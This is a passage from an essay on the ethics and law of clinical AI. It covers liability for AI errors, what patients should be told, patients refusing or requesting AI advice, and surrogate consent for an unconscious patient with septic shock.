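Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, argue that accountability usually follows the person who makes the decision. A clinician who reviews and endorses the AI's advice remains accountable, but if nobody reviews it, accountability becomes unclear and the patient may have no one to hold responsible. Mello similarly complains that Utah's contract is murky on Doctronic's accountability if a wrong renewal injures a patient. The state says its new agreement with August AI has clearer liability provisions.

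A family could sue the hospital for choosing the system carelessly or failing to monitor it. They could also sue the developer for selling a defective product, but they would have to show a defect. If the system is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and specialists are right in 800, its being wrong about their father doesn't clearly show a defect. If nobody can follow its reasoning, the family may be unable to say what went wrong. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. American law is less settled on how far product liability covers software.

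If nobody can prove fault, the loss stays with the family, even though the hospital and the developer benefit from the system and can insure against its mistakes. It would be fairer for one of them to compensate patients without requiring that proof. If two in every 1,000 recommendations caused harm costing $500,000 each, this would add $1,000 to the price of each recommendation. But the scheme could cover only errors that someone discovers, and most errors in recommendations about hydrocortisone would never be discovered.

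Who pays also affects how developers design a system. If Doctronic had to pay for harmful renewals but not for unnecessary referrals, it would have a reason to make its chatbot refer more patients. For a repeat prescription, an unnecessary referral takes up some of the patient's time. In intensive care, a system that passed every difficult case to a specialist would protect its developer from blame but lose much of its value.

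### What the patient should be told

Brown and Yamoah call an AI autonomous if it analyses a patient's own data and produces an output for someone to act on, without requiring a human to review it first. They regard this as a medical act and therefore think ordinary consent extends to it, giving patients a right to know that it is happening, to refuse it and to ask for a human review.

Brown and Yamoah describe places where patients have none of these protections. In Tanzania, software can read chest X-rays for tuberculosis at sites without anyone trained to interpret them. The software had an AUC of 0.84 in an early validation there, so it makes mistakes. Someone whose tuberculosis it misses may go home untreated and infect others. They report that patients aren't told that software has read their X-ray or how often it is wrong, and have no formal way to request that a clinician verify the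 result. Their other cases are eye and tuberculosis screening in Zambia and symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana.

How much a patient needs to hear depends on what the system does. Doctors don't usually mention every risk calculator they consult, and few patients would want them to. If the system has the final say, the patient should know that before it decides. He should also know when the system and the specialist disagree about a serious treatment, since many people would want to take that into account. In the invented case, the specialist could tell the man's wife:

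- that the system advises against the drug and she favours it;
- what the two forecasts are, and that no trial has confirmed the gap between them;
- who will make the decision;
- what each choice could mean for his life after intensive care.

She shouldn't present the printed sentences about lactate and acidity as the system's actual reasons unless someone has tested whether they are. During a silent trial she wouldn't see the advice, so she could disclose only that the trial was taking place.

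### Refusing the system or demanding it

A competent patient can refuse treatment, and it would be odd if he had to accept a machine's judgement to be treated at all. A hospital should therefore let him have a doctor decide without the system. If a trial has shown the system to be better, the doctor should tell him that refusing it lowers his chance of getting the right decision, from 90 percent to 80 in the earlier example.

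The right to refuse is of little use without an alternative. Where no one else can read the X-ray, a patient who declines the software may go without a diagnosis. Patients in Utah choose to visit Doctronic's website and can see their own doctor instead, but a patient who arrives unconscious in intensive care cannot make that choice.

Patients can't generally insist on a treatment that their doctors consider unsuitable, and a hospital has no duty to follow a medical AI that nobody has shown to be safe. If the hospital already uses the system, a patient can reasonably ask for its recommendation, much as they might ask for a second doctor's opinion. If good trials showed that the system saved lives, a hospital that could afford it would need a strong reason not to use it, and patients might eventually argue in court that refusing was negligent.

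### Patients who can't speak for themselves

The man with septic shock can't consent, so his wife or another representative has to say what he would have wanted. If no one can be reached in time, doctors may give urgent treatment without consent. Neither arrangement settles whose judgement the hospital should follow about hydrocortisone.

His wife is even less able than the specialist to check the system's forecast. It would be wrong to ask her to decide whether it is right and then treat her answer as permission for whatever followed. But she may know whether he would accept a greater risk of early death for a better chance of living independently. She may also know that he distrusted computers, or that he always wanted the best odds, however they were calculated. Relatives often misjudge such preferences, so the specialist should ask what he said or did that supports her answer.

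For patients who left no instructions, the hospital needs a published default that it can defend. The citizens' juries preferred accuracy in medical cases, which is some support for following a system with proven results, but no hospital yet has such results for advice on steroids. Until one does, the default should leave the decision with the specialist. Before planned surgery, hospitals can ask patients whether they would want such a system to decide for them if they became critically ill.
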